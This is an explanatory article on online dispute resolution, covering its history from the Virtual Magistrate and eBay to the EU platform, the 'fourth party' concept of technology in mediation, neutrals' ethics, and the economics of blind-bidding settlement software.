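# AI in online dispute resolution: the "fourth party" and what AI tools do in settling legal disputes

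## What online dispute resolution is and where it came from

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute wholly or partly through software and online communication. The earliest projects dealt with quarrels between internet users, but people have since also used ODR for disputes that began offline, such as insurance claims, divorces and traffic tickets. ODR grew out of alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means settling a dispute without a court judgment, chiefly by negotiation, mediation or arbitration. These differ in who decides the outcome and what binds the parties.

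### Negotiation, mediation and arbitration

Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a secondhand camera that arrives with a cracked lens. The buyer wants a refund, but the seller blames the courier.

In a negotiation, the buyer and seller try to settle the dispute on their own. They trade messages, and the seller might offer $30 while the buyer holds out for $60. Neither is bound until both accept a deal, which then becomes an ordinary contract.

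In a mediation, a neutral third person joins the buyer and seller. The mediator may talk to each side separately, and might learn that the seller has a spare lens or that the buyer would happily keep the camera at half price. The *E-Commerce and Development Report 2003* (2003) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, gives the example of a settlement that includes a discount on a future purchase, which a court would be unlikely to order. But the mediator cannot impose a settlement. If the buyer still refuses, the mediation ends without an agreement.

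In an arbitration, the parties hand the decision to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose authority comes from their agreement, usually a clause in a contract. The arbitrator looks at the listing and the photographs and orders a refund of $100. This decision, called the award, binds the seller even if the seller disagrees with it. A court can set an award aside, but only on limited grounds, usually procedural, and generally not because the arbitrator was wrong about the lens. If the seller lives abroad, the 1958 New York Convention lets courts in any country that has joined it enforce the award. Melamed (2019) writes in *Online Dispute Resolution*, a chapter for practising lawyers, that arbitrators have complete decision-making power and mediators have "absolutely zero".

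Either side in a negotiation can ignore a program's suggestion of $60, but in an arbitration that figure may become the result.

All three procedures need the parties' consent, whereas in a lawsuit the state can compel the defendant to take part. Consent to arbitration often comes long before the dispute, in standard terms that few buyers read. In 2003 UNCTAD reported that most European jurisdictions were likely to treat such arbitration clauses as unfair to consumers, while American courts usually enforced them unless they were "unconscionable", for instance because the fees would keep the consumer from bringing a claim.

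Fees are the other difficulty. A qualified arbitrator costs too much for a dispute over a $100 camera. Colin Rule, who joined eBay in 2003 to run its dispute resolution, put the average eBay dispute at about $100. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Rule (2017) writes that it is hard to persuade anyone to pay $30 to resolve a dispute over $50. Without software, the realistic option for claims of this size was mostly to give up.

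It is harder to define where ODR begins. Melamed asks whether it counts as ODR when a mediator joins an argument that the parties are already having by email, or when the same mediator then meets each of them for coffee, and concludes that the line between "online" and "face-to-face" is a false one. Roger Smith's definition in *ODR* has two parts, technology that overcomes distance and technology that automates the processing of information. A video call only overcomes distance, while nearly all the controversy about AI in disputes concerns automated information processing.

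### The university projects

Until 1992 the US National Science Foundation, which then managed the internet, banned commercial use of it, so there were no online purchases to dispute. Ethan Katsh, a legal scholar at the University of Massachusetts, dates the start of the field to the years just after the ban ended. In *ODR*, a history from 2011, Katsh writes that in 1996 law reviews published the first articles on the subject, and a foundation held the first conference and funded the launch of three projects: the Virtual Magistrate, the Online Ombuds Office at Massachusetts, and a scheme for family disputes at the University of Maryland.

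The Virtual Magistrate is the easiest to follow because its executive director wrote an account of it eleven weeks after the launch. Gellman (1996) explains in *A Brief History of the Virtual Magistrate Project* that the organisers wanted to help the operators of online services, who kept receiving complaints that a posting was defamatory or infringed copyright and had no good way to judge them. An online arbitrator would rule quickly, and only on whether the posting should stay up. The project had $75,000. The American Arbitration Association took in the cases, and Villanova University ran a message system that copied every submission to everyone involved. Eight magistrates signed up, including Katsh.

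The organisers first aimed to decide each case within 48 hours, but their tests showed that ordinary email delays made this unrealistic, so they moved to 72 hours or three business days. The project opened on March 4, 1996, and the *New York Times* and *Newsweek* covered it. In its first six weeks it received three complaints and accepted none. The first, about a computer bought from a retailer, fell outside the project's scope, as the cracked camera complaint would have. In the other two, the parties were hostile to each other, and although the project's message system was ready, it had no way to persuade them to take part.

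The Online Ombuds Office used human mediators who worked over a network. According to UNCTAD, its first case was between a website owner and a local newspaper that alleged copyright infringement. *Digital Justice* (Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh, 2014) describes this phase as "Online ADR", in which mediators used their existing skills online instead of in a meeting room.

### eBay and the first companies

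Pierre Omidyar founded the auction site eBay in September 1995. By 1999 it had enough unhappy buyers and sellers that it asked Katsh's centre to find out whether anyone could mediate their disputes online. eBay put a link on a rather obscure help page, and almost 200 disputes arrived in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's interview clip *The Evolution of ODR*, Katsh says he thinks the link went up in March 1999. He guesses that those 200 cases took more human effort than the sixty million a year that eBay later processed by software.

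Email and human mediators could not have coped with numbers much larger than that, so eBay turned to a start-up, SquareTrade. The book *Digital Justice* (Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy, 2017) describes how the company identified the parts of mediation that software could do and built web forms through which buyer and seller exchanged their positions. The forms also encouraged both sides to see that the problem was usually an accident and seldom fraud. In this setting, Katsh and Janet Rifkin came to call technology a "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the neutral. Between March 2000 and UNCTAD's 2003 report, SquareTrade handled more than 300,000 disputes, most of them from eBay.

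Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. Katsh, for example, co-directed the eBay project and advised SquareTrade, according to the University of Haifa profile page *Prof. Ethan Katsh*. The accounts differ on some details. Rule says that the pilot grew into SquareTrade and that eBay took the work in-house in 2003, while Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy say that eBay chose SquareTrade, which then handled eBay's disputes until 2004. A gradual handover would fit both dates.

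Other companies entered the field during the dot-com boom, and many failed. UNCTAD counted 24 ODR companies in 2000, and 11 of them had gone out of business by March 2003. By then, however, its list had grown to more than forty providers, and the additions included old institutions such as the American Arbitration Association. Cybersettle and Smartsettle were among the companies that survived. Cybersettle began with insurance claims and later took on claims against New York City. In 1999 ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, introduced a procedure for domain name disputes, which had handled more than 7,000 of them by 2003. In 2002 an Israeli service called Benoam began arbitrating between insurance companies over minor car accidents.

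These schemes seem to have attracted cases, when the Virtual Magistrate had attracted none, because both sides had a reason or an obligation to take part. eBay controlled the accounts of both buyer and seller. Anyone who registered a domain name had to accept ICANN's procedure as a condition of registration. Insurance companies deal with each other repeatedly over minor car damage, so they have good reason to agree on a cheap routine.

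### Courts, and the European Union's platform

Courts were slower. For years they had posted forms and general information on their websites and let lawyers file documents electronically, but their procedures stayed the same. Around 2016 some courts began to design new procedures for online use. *The New New Courts* (Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh, 2017) lists the early examples. British Columbia opened an online tribunal for small claims of up to C$5,000 and for certain disputes between neighbours. In July 2016 the United Kingdom announced a £730 million court reform that included an online court for claims of up to £25,000. A few dozen American state courts were using a product called Matterhorn for traffic violations and outstanding warrants. Rechtwijzer, a Dutch platform for divorcing couples, had already closed.

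These systems made ODR more than ADR at a distance, since legislation sent cases to the tribunal in British Columbia whether or not the parties agreed. The change also revived an old debate. American courts had been sending cases to mediation since the last quarter of the twentieth century, largely to save time and money. Critics such as the law professor Owen Fiss objected that private settlement deprives courts of the cases through which they develop the law, and others feared that weaker parties would do worse in private. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh think software can reduce this tradeoff between speed and fairness, because it can give people without lawyers information that fits their own case and it leaves data that others can check. They also concede that relying on algorithms and data brings its own dangers.

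The European Union tried something more modest on a far larger scale. A 2013 regulation required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to build a single website for disputes over online purchases. The site had been running since 2016, according to a Commission proposal sent to the Council of the European Union. A consumer filled in a complaint there and asked the trader to agree to an alternative dispute resolution (ADR) body from an approved list. Every online trader in the Union had to link to the site.

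The platform stopped taking complaints on March 20, 2025, and the law behind it lapsed on July 20. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), it was closed because few of the two to three million people who visited each year filed a complaint, and traders agreed to only 2 percent of the requests. About 200 cases a year reached an ADR body across the whole Union, which implies roughly 10,000 complaints, or one for every 200 to 300 visitors. According to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)647* (2023), the Commission expected closing the site to save €600,000 a year. That is roughly €3,000 for each case that reached an ADR body.

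The figure of 200 slightly understates how much the platform helped. According to a Commission report on the EU Monitor site, the great majority of traders either stayed silent or offered to settle with the consumer directly. Some buyers who aren't counted in the 200 therefore probably got refunds because they had complained on the platform. But traders could stay silent without penalty, and no improvement to the website would have changed that.

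### Three generations of tools

Technically, the EU platform was an online form connected to a mailbox. It belongs to the first generation of ODR tools, which carry messages while people do all the judging. This generation includes email, discussion lists, web forms, shared documents, video calls, and the Virtual Magistrate's message system.

In the second generation, the software applies rules that a person has written. One example is eBay's procedure for unpaid items, which Rule's team rebuilt in the years after 2003. A buyer who won an auction and did not pay received a strike, and at first three strikes meant exclusion from the site. Buyers could appeal. The software granted every first appeal automatically and passed only second appeals to staff. Buyers did not know that a first appeal always succeeded. Because 98 percent of appeals came from buyers with a single strike, staff had to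 read only a few thousand of the millions of cases a year. Programs that compare two secret offers and announce a deal if the offers are close enough also apply fixed rules.

The third generation consists of learned models, which are trained on data rather than given written rules. Engineers give a program many past examples, such as the facts and outcomes of old tenancy cases, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers come close to the recorded ones. The resulting model may predict new cases well, but it has no line of code that a losing party could point to as mistaken.

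Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next fragment of a word across a very large body of text. Further training teaches them to follow instructions and answer questions. Given the messages about the camera, an LLM can summarise them, draft the buyer's complaint, propose a figure, or write the reasons for an award. It generates text piece by piece, according to what is likely to come next, and this process does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. A hallucination is false content that an LLM presents as real. The usual legal example is a court decision that does not exist, cited with plausible parties, a date and a page number. Connecting the model to a database of real documents makes hallucinations rarer but does not eliminate them. A program with fixed rules also makes mistakes, but it makes the same one every time,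 and somebody can find and correct it.

The generations overlap, and one platform may use all three at once. People have called all three "AI", so readers can learn little about a tool from that label alone. When the Commission estimated the cost of replacing its platform, it allowed up to €100,000 a year for tools that would direct consumers to the right ADR body, and gave chatbots with artificial intelligence as an example. A short list of fixed questions could do the same. Likewise, eBay's sixty million disputes a year are not evidence of what LLMs can settle, because Katsh gives that number for 2010, long before any LLM could have read a complaint.

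## The "fourth party": the concept and the disputes about it

Katsh and Rifkin set out the idea in "Introducing the Fourth Party", a chapter of their book *Online Dispute Resolution: Resolving Conflicts in Cyberspace* (2001). In the camera dispute, the buyer and the seller are the first two parties. The third party is the mediator or arbitrator, also called the neutral, who has no stake in the result. The fourth party is whatever technology works alongside them, such as a web form, a store of messages or a program that compares two offers.

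Lawyers already called mediators and arbitrators "third-party neutrals", so "fourth party" continued the numbering. The reason for calling a web form a party is less obvious.

### Why a party and not a tool

The term "fourth party" arose partly for practical reasons. Wing and Rainey, in *Online Dispute Resolution and the Development of Theory*, trace it to disputes between strangers who had traded online and could not realistically sit down with a mediator. Help also had to reach them online, so the technology had to do some of what a mediator does by being in the room.

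The other reason was the fourth party's influence on how people communicate and negotiate, which UNCTAD described when it took up the idea two years after the book. A telephone adds little to the mediator's voice, but SquareTrade's web forms did more than carry messages. They asked what had gone wrong and what solution each side wanted, which left buyers and sellers less room for free-text complaint and seems to have lowered the anger between them. Although no algorithm analysed their answers, UNCTAD credited the site with a kind of "virtual presence", since the forms did some of what a mediator would otherwise have done. It added that the more technology takes part in a negotiation, the harder it becomes to tell negotiation from mediation.

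Melamed repeats UNCTAD's list of the early functions: discuss, store, schedule, evaluate, calculate, calendar, display, survey, draft, monitor and enforce. UNCTAD regarded many of these as information management that mostly saved time. Scheduling, for instance, is tedious by telephone but easy when everyone is in one room with a calendar. Randall Butler, an American lawyer who mediated class actions with hundreds of plaintiffs, found that traditional mediation worked less well the more parties there were, and used a website to let their lawyers exchange information when it suited them. But the list also includes "evaluate", "draft" and "enforce", and evaluating the evidence and drafting the award are most of an arbitrator's job.

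Katsh and Rifkin did not expect software to take over the neutral third party's job, at least at first. In UNCTAD's summary, the fourth party "need not replace the third party, but it can displace it". "Displace" here means that the neutral makes room for an electronic assistant. The legal scholar Aura Esther Vilalta, citing the same pages of the book, calls the technology's functions "facilitative and consultative".

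Later accounts gave the fourth party a larger role. In 2011 Katsh wrote that it still mainly assisted the neutral, and that its ability to carry messages had developed further than its ability to process information. Katsh expected the processing to catch up, making the fourth party "likely to encroach" on the neutral's role, much as mediators and arbitrators had once encroached on the courts. *Designing Ethical Online Dispute Resolution Systems* (Wing, Martinez and colleagues, 2021), which Katsh co-wrote, describes technology as helping people settle disputes "with or without a third party". The name "fourth party" no longer makes sense when there is no third party.

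### What it does now and may do next

Colin Rule, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, sorts the fourth party's work into today's and tomorrow's in *AI and Online Dispute Resolution* (2026), his lecture slides for law students. Today's work is intake and diagnosis, payments, case administration, notifications, document management, scheduling and assisted negotiation. Tomorrow's is research, case evaluation, coaching, rewording hostile messages, drafting, enforcement and automated negotiation. Case evaluation includes estimating the range of deals both sides would accept.

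The division between the two lists is already out of date, because another of the slides names products that negotiators can use now, including tools for case evaluation, research and drafting. One of the evaluation tools comes from a company called FourthParty.ai.

The 2021 paper's list of possible future functions, quoted in Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024), ends with "binding algorithmic evaluations", which means software that decides disputes. The slides have no such item. The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI Arbitrator that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review.

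Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh named this period "The Age of AI-DR" in the subtitle of a 2021 chapter. Vertin's *AI in Mediation* cites the chapter for the view that AI will narrow the gap between public and private dispute resolution. For example, a program trained on court rulings can give people in a private negotiation an estimate of what a judge would award, so past rulings might influence their settlement. Vertin also notes that some American state courts use algorithms to handle small money claims and traffic tickets, which makes them more like private platforms such as eBay.

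### The provider as a fifth party

All these accounts leave out the company that runs the software. In *The Third Party and Beyond* (2006), the Dutch legal scholar Arno Lodder observed that one of the four parties isn't human and argued for a fifth, the provider of the technology. More broadly, Lodder claimed that relations between the people involved are more complicated online than offline, both practically and legally.

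The picture of four parties at one table leaves out several relationships in the camera dispute. Offline, the buyer and seller agree on a mediator, who has obligations to both. Online, they have also accepted a platform's terms of use, and the mediator may have a contract with the platform and depend on it for cases. The platform can change a form, a deadline or a fee without asking any of them. If it uses a large language model, it may be renting that model from another company that knows nothing about the dispute.

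Lodder's addition also changes what the fourth party is. If the provider counts as a separate party, the software is something it made and operates, and questions about whose interests the software serves can be put to the provider. eBay, for example, wanted buyers to trust strangers enough to keep buying. That was a respectable aim, but neither the buyer nor the seller in a particular dispute had chosen it.

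### What the neutral owes the parties

Daniel Rainey, a mediator who has worked with dispute technology since the 1990s, argues in *Third-Party Ethics in the Age of the Fourth Party* (2014) that the neutral's traditional duties all still apply when technology is used, but that each now requires more of the neutral. In 2014, Rainey asked about sixty American lawyers and dispute professionals whether they used information technology in their practice, and all of them raised their hands. When Rainey asked who had thought about its effect on the ethics of their practice, only one person raised a hand.

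Confidentiality is the clearest example, because a mediator promises to keep secrets but administrators of the online system can usually read what the parties type. Rainey thinks mediators must therefore understand the basics of how a system works and describe its risks honestly, so that the parties can decide whether to accept them. However, every serious breach Rainey had seen as a mediator came from parties copying and passing around paper.

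Self-determination is the principle that the parties decide freely about both the process and the result. The American model standards for mediators list the things parties may choose, including the mediator and the design of the process, and Rainey would add the platform. A mediator who strongly favors one system may push people onto it, and one who distrusts technology may refuse parties who would be happier online. If one party struggles with the software, the mediator has to notice and perhaps stop using it.

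Competence is a harder problem, since almost anyone in the United States can set up as a mediator, and the forty-hour course that courts usually require seldom covers technology. Conflicts of interest are harder still. Rainey asks whether mediators who have invested in a platform may steer clients to it, and compares them with doctors who refer patients to scanners they partly own. On the other hand, nobody objects when mediators use flip charts they have bought. Rainey leaves the question open. The comparison with flip charts seems weak for the newest systems, which can propose settlements.

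Rainey then notes that designers' choices affect who can use a system and how. An earlier paper that Rainey co-wrote argued that the fourth party, like everyone else involved, has its own biases and cultural assumptions. Rainey drew a similar lesson from a mid-2000s research project on mediation software. The team tried to describe face-to-face mediation exactly and then build an online version, but the result was a subtly different process.

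### Supportive and substantive AI

Writers on AI in mediation commonly distinguish two approaches. In the supportive approach, a human mediator runs the process and uses AI to help. In the substantive approach, which some call "substitutive", AI takes over functions of the mediator, for example by asking each side for its account and proposals, then putting together a settlement. Beretta, in *The Use of Technology in Dispute Resolution*, quotes an Australian advisory council that made a similar distinction in 2016 between technology that supports people and technology that replaces them. The council added a third function, changing how offline dispute resolution works.

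The division between supportive and substitutive tools is hard to apply. Ryan Searson's article in Colorado Lawyer classes Family Winner, an Australian program for divorcing couples, as supportive. Each spouse enters the items in dispute and what they are worth to them, and the program proposes a division that the couple can accept or reject. The same article classes Split-Up as substitutive. Split-Up examines 94 factors in a divorce and suggests an outcome based on earlier cases with similar facts. Both programs make suggestions that nobody has to follow. Family Winner bases its suggestion on the couple's own preferences and Split-Up on past cases, but that difference has nothing to do with whether a human still does the mediating.

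Some software barely fits either category because there is no mediator for it to support or replace. OurFamilyWizard, an app for separated parents, has a feature called ToneMeter that marks words in a draft message that the other parent may find aggressive or hurtful. The parent can rewrite the message or send it unchanged. Vertin points out that mediators also encourage people to phrase things better, and that leaving the choice to the parent respects self-determination.

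In *Conflict Engagement and ICT*, a 2017 keynote, Rainey used the car industry's scale of automation to describe degrees of automation in dispute resolution. Rainey put eBay-style systems at about the level of smart cruise control and predicted "driverless mediation", in which an AI program acts as a "virtual Third/Fourth Party". That phrase leaves open whether the program would be the third party or the fourth.

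### One dispute in four steps

Suppose the camera dispute goes to a platform that assigns a human mediator. The buyer still wants $60 back, and the seller still offers $30.

The software first schedules a call by finding an hour when all three people are free, then sends reminders. This is clerical work rather than mediation, but scheduling rules can decide a case. If the platform closes every complaint after two missed appointments, a buyer who works nights may lose without anyone looking at the lens, and whoever wrote the rule, rather than the neutral, will have settled the dispute.

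Next, the software summarises the forty messages in half a page for the mediator. The summary leaves out the seller's mention of a spare lens in a drawer. The two might settle without any money changing hands if the mediator knew about the lens, but otherwise they haggle over a sum between $30 and $60. A mediator who also skims the messages will catch the omission, but one with fifty cases that day probably won't. Although the software has only "supported" the mediator, it has hidden the best settlement. If the platform sends its summary straight to the buyer and seller as a fair restatement of their positions, it is doing something that mediators regard as a central part of their craft.

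Suppose the software suggests settling for $45. If only the mediator sees the figure, it is advice, like a colleague's opinion. If the buyer and seller see it, it is a proposal, and they will reasonably wonder who is making it. SquareTrade told its users that its human mediators would recommend a resolution only if both sides agreed to have one. A program that shows them a figure without that agreement therefore does more than those mediators did. Either side may refuse, but the one who refuses then has a specific figure to argue against.

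Finally, the software decides. The platform takes $45 from the seller's account and pays the buyer.

In mediation, the software has gone from fourth party to third party by the second or third step, as soon as its output reaches the disputants without a person in between. A mediator can only help people talk, restate what they say and suggest solutions, so a program that does these things directly fills the whole role. In arbitration, the change comes at the fourth step, because an arbitrator is defined by the power to make a binding decision. But an arbitrator who signs every draft without reading the file has handed the role to the software before that step.

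Whether a program is "supportive" or "substantive" depends more on how it is used than on the program itself. The same language model, proposing the same $45, is supportive when a mediator has the authority, information and time to reject the figure, and substantive when any of these is missing. A platform can therefore move from supportive to substantive use without changing its software, by giving each mediator more cases and so less time for each.

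Lodder's fifth party complicates the last step. When eBay's system granted every first appeal automatically, the people who wrote the rule in effect made the decision. One could say the provider acted as the neutral. This is less clear with a learned model, because nobody chose $45, although the provider chose the training data and the goal and decided to let the result take effect.

### Does the metaphor help?

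The argument for the metaphor is that it makes the technology's influence visible, because people stop noticing tools, especially ones that work. A mediator who thinks of the platform as a participant rather than a meeting room is more likely to ask who invited it, what it knows and whether it favours one side. Rainey's proposal that parties should choose the platform, as they choose the mediator, comes from this way of thinking. So does a requirement in the International Mediation Institute's standards for online mediators that mediators be transparent about the institution and "the fourth party" as well as about themselves. The institute, a non-profit body in The Hague, published the standards with Rainey's help.

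A sceptic can answer that disclosure doesn't need the metaphor. People know that a shopkeeper's scale may be rigged, and inspectors check scales without calling them parties. The term also had a poor record of getting people to notice ethical problems with technology. Thirteen years after it was introduced, Rainey found that only one person in about sixty had thought about technology and ethics, though many in that audience may never have heard the term.

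The main objection to the metaphor is that it misdescribes software in a way that lets people avoid responsibility. Unlike software, a party has interests, can make and break promises, and can answer for what it does. The sentence "The fourth party suggested $45" names no responsible person, which might suit the platform. When a mediator proposes a foolish figure, the buyer can ask why, complain to a professional body or warn other people about that mediator. A language model will also give a fluent answer when the buyer asks why, but it may have produced that explanation the same way it produced the figure, and the explanation need not describe how the figure came about.

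Defenders of the term can fairly reply that the third party isn't supposed to have a stake in the dispute either. "Party" in this phrase has always meant a participant in the process, not someone with something to win. Their reply about accountability is weaker but has some merit. According to Rainey, human mediators in most places need no licence, so they are less tightly controlled than critics assume. Lodder's fifth party is a better answer because it keeps the metaphor's emphasis on influence and assigns responsibility to a company that a court can identify.

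A platform's software takes part in every dispute on the platform, while a person at the table deals with one at a time. The image of a fourth person at the table obscures this difference, and neither side says much about the problem it creates. Rainey noted a benefit in 2014, which is that a system that stores its cases can show a neutral how disputes of a certain kind usually end. But a bias in the software, unlike a bias in one mediator, affects all the cases in the same direction, and someone who sees only one dispute can't detect it.

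### Can software be a neutral at all?

Much of the writing against replacing human mediators with AI is about ability. Searson argues that good mediators need empathy and that fairness is too subjective for software, and concludes that AI should assist human mediators. Vertin reaches the same conclusion largely by citing Searson, so it adds little independent support. Searson also quotes ChatGPT saying that it cannot replace a human mediator, but this shows little beyond what a 2023 chatbot tended to write about itself. The claim that dispute resolution programs neglect fairness goes back to a 2005 paper on Family Winner, which worked from numbers that each spouse typed in, so it is weak evidence about systems that can read a whole correspondence.

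The point about fairness is more interesting than the evidence for it. Searson lists four competing rules that people apply: equality, need, generosity and equity, which means sharing according to what each person deserves. Under equality, the buyer and seller might each bear $50 of the loss. Under equity, the split depends on who packed the camera badly. Software can ask the buyer which rule they hold, though no formula can determine it, and a human mediator doesn't know either until the buyer says so.

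Rule would rather drop the comparison. One of the slides asks whether a submarine is good at swimming, and the next asks whether the swimmer Michael Phelps is a bad submarine. The slides suggest that software may help people reach a settlement without doing what mediators do. This works if a settlement is all the parties want. But many mediators would say that part of what they offer is another person who listens, which a machine doesn't provide even if it reaches the same figure. Surveys and experiments could test whether disputants agree with those mediators.

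Software may also be a better neutral than a person in some respects. Searson grants that human mediators tire, hold biases and sometimes let secrets slip. According to a chapter on negotiation software that Katsh quotes, parties will give a computer accurate information that they would never give each other and might not trust to a human mediator. A party might enter $55 as acceptable while telling everyone else that $30 is the limit. This could be a large advantage, since a neutral that knows both sides' real limits can see at once whether a deal is possible. But parties who disclose their limits this way are trusting whoever can read the database.

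There seems to be no barrier in principle to software acting as a mediator. A mediator can't impose anything, so if both people know they are dealing with software, know who runs it, and still want its help, it is hard to say what would make the process illegitimate. Arbitration is different, because courts will enforce the result against someone who thinks it wrong. The loser is entitled to a decision-maker who considered the case and had no reason to favour the winner. Software may meet a version of that standard, and some human arbitrators may not. Still, the company behind the software may be paid by one side or depend on one kind of customer, and Rule has warned in slides that "it's easy to build an online kangaroo court". UNCTAD observed in 2003 that arbitration is generally easier to build as software than mediation, because it needs fewer exchanges and less sense of the parties' emotions.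 This adds to the worry, because a mistake in arbitration binds the parties.

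## How bidding and preference software finds a settlement

With bidding software, a second-generation tool, each side enters numbers and the program calculates whether a deal is possible. It needs no information about the law or the facts of the case, and how well it works depends mostly on the numbers people choose.

### Reservation points and the bargaining zone

A reservation point is the worst deal a party would still accept. In a dispute over money, it is the lowest amount the claimant would take or the highest amount the other party would pay. It usually depends on what the party expects to happen without a deal.

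Suppose an injured driver claims $60,000 from an insurance company. The driver sees an 80 percent chance that a court would award the full sum, and otherwise expects nothing. A lawsuit would cost the driver $10,000. Going to court is then worth $48,000 minus $10,000, so the driver should accept anything above $38,000. The insurer puts the driver's chance at 60 percent and its own legal costs at $8,000, so it expects a trial to cost $36,000 plus $8,000, or $44,000. Any settlement between $38,000 and $44,000, a range called the bargaining zone, leaves both sides better off than they expect to be after a trial.

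The zone exists even though the two sides disagree about the case. Their estimates of the average award are $12,000 apart, but settling saves them a combined $18,000 in costs, which leaves a zone $6,000 wide. If the insurer put the driver's chance of winning below 50 percent, there would be no zone.

Neither side knows the other's reservation point, and both have reason to hide their own. If the driver admits that $38,000 is enough, the insurer will offer $38,000. Each side therefore opens far from its limit and may delay making a reasonable offer because the other side would see it as weakness.

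### Blind bidding

In blind bidding, each side gives its figure to software instead of to the other side. *Settlement Escrows* (Gertner and Miller, 1995) analysed an early form of the idea for lawsuits. An agent would collect a secret offer and a secret demand. If the offer exceeded the demand, the court would impose a settlement at the midpoint, and otherwise both figures would stay secret. The opponent would learn little from a failed offer, so reasonable offers would be less risky and could come sooner.

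Cybersettle turned this into a business, and its inventors, Burchetta and Brofman, describe the steps in their patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*. The insurer enters up to three offers, one for each round. The system then contacts the claimant's lawyer, who must agree to be bound by any settlement the software finds. The lawyer enters up to three demands, usually within thirty days. The software compares the first demand with the first offer, the second with the second, and so on. If a pair doesn't produce a settlement, the software deletes it and tells both sides only that the round failed.

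In one version of the rule, a case settles at the midpoint if the offer is at least 70 percent of the demand or within $5,000 of it. In another, the offer and demand must be within 20 percent of each other, and if the offer equals or exceeds the demand, the insurer pays the demand. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a simpler practice at Cybersettle, where the offer must exceed the demand and the case then settles at the midpoint.

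The table shows three rounds under a plain 70 percent rule, without the $5,000 alternative.

| Round | Demand | Offer | Offer as share of demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $25,000 | 42% | No settlement |
| 2 | $50,000 | $33,000 | 66% | No settlement |
| 3 | $42,000 | $40,000 | 95% | Settles at $41,000 |

The software compares only figures from the same round. If the driver had repeated the second demand of $50,000 in the third and last round, the insurer's offer of $40,000 would have been 80 percent of it, and the case would have settled at $45,000. The driver loses $4,000 by lowering the demand in that round, but has no way of knowing it.

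### How shading kills a deal

Bidders shade a bid when they enter a figure more favourable to themselves than their real limit. Under a 70 percent rule, some shading helps them avoid a settlement worse than that limit. For example, an insurer that entered its true limit of $44,000 against a demand of $62,800 would have to pay about $53,400. Burchetta and Brofman's system therefore includes a calculator that shows an insurer entering $70,000 that it might pay as much as $85,000.

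The insurer in the example can protect itself by offering no more than about $36,200, since the highest possible settlement is then $44,000. The driver can do the same by demanding at least $44,700. With those two bids the case settles at about $40,500. If both sides always shaded their bids only as much as they needed to protect themselves, the software would find a deal whenever a bargaining zone existed. But a rule without a band would find just as many deals if both sides bid honestly, so the band only offsets the shading that it makes necessary.

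People also shade their bids to get a better price. Suppose the driver, who would take $38,000, demands $50,000, and the insurer, who would pay $44,000, offers $33,000. The offer is 66 percent of the demand, so the case does not settle, although both would have accepted any figure from $38,000 to $44,000. An offer of $35,000 would have settled it at $42,500, and a demand of $47,000 would have settled it at $40,000. Both sides had a reason to shade. Every $1,000 the driver adds to the demand brings $500 more if the case still settles, but it also raises the risk of no settlement.

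A cleverer rule cannot remove this problem entirely. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that when a seller and a buyer bargain over one object, no procedure can produce a deal in every case where the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's and in no other case. The result carries over to lawsuits if one thinks of the driver as selling the claim to the insurer. The proof assumes that each side knows its own limit and regards the other's as a random draw from a known range, independent of its own. Every value in each range must be possible, and the two ranges must overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal exists. The proof also assumes that both sides care only about their average gain in money, that either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and that no outsider adds money.

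The theorem covers haggling as well as software. Any bargaining procedure could in principle be replaced by a program in which both sides enter their true limits and the program shades them exactly as the two sides would have done themselves. The outcome would be the same, and neither side would have a reason to lie. It is therefore enough to examine procedures in which honesty is in each side's interest.

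Software can encourage honest bids by having the insurer pay the driver's figure and the driver receive the insurer's figure. Each party's bid then affects only whether there is a deal, so exaggerating can lose a good deal but never improves the price. However, if the driver bids $38,000 and the insurer bids $44,000, the insurer pays $38,000, the driver receives $44,000, and someone else has to supply the other $6,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that any procedure that encourages honest bids and reaches every deal both sides would accept needs outside money. If each side's limit were equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100,000, the subsidy would average at least $16,667 per dispute.

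They also use the same ranges to work out how well the parties can do without a subsidy. In the best available procedure, both sides bid, and if the offer exceeds the demand, the case settles at the midpoint. In equilibrium, meaning that each side's bidding is its best response to the other's, the driver with a limit of $38,000 demands about $50,300 and the insurer with a limit of $44,000 offers about $37,700, so they miss a deal that both could accept. The case settles only when the insurer's limit is at least $25,000 above the driver's. Their result implies that the procedure loses about 44 percent of the possible deals but only 16 percent of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the ones with the least to share.

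Real disputes do not fit all of the theorem's assumptions. In a lawsuit, both sides' limits depend on what the same court is likely to do, so they are not independent. The theorem also assumes that any value is possible, and its result can fail when only a few are. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, then produces every trade that would benefit both. A settlement platform that knew its disputes came in a few standard sizes might come closer to reaching every worthwhile settlement than the theorem suggests.

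### Do wider bands help?

In 2004 most blind bidding providers used a 30 percent band, according to *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements* (Gabuthy and Marchand, 2004). In the paper's model, the defendant pays the demand if the offer covers it, and the midpoint if the demand is up to 30 percent above the offer. Without a band, the offer does not affect the settlement amount, so the defendant's best strategy is to offer the most they are willing to pay. With the band, the best offer drops to about 79 percent of that limit, while the claimant's best demand barely changes. Adding 30 percent to the lower offer reaches only about 103 percent of the limit, so the band produces hardly any additional settlements.

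They tested this in a laboratory over 40 rounds of bargaining, with and without the band. The two sides' limits usually overlapped in half of the treatments and overlapped less often in the other half. A later version, *Does resorting to online dispute resolution promote agreements* (Gabuthy, Jacquemet and Marchand, 2008), concluded that the rule tends to "chill" bargaining because it rewards people for misstating their limits. According to the *Dossier “Economie Expérimentale”* (2022) from the French economics centre BETA, the band did not change how claimants bid, but it made defendants more aggressive when the conflict was moderate. It produced more agreements only when the conflict was severe.

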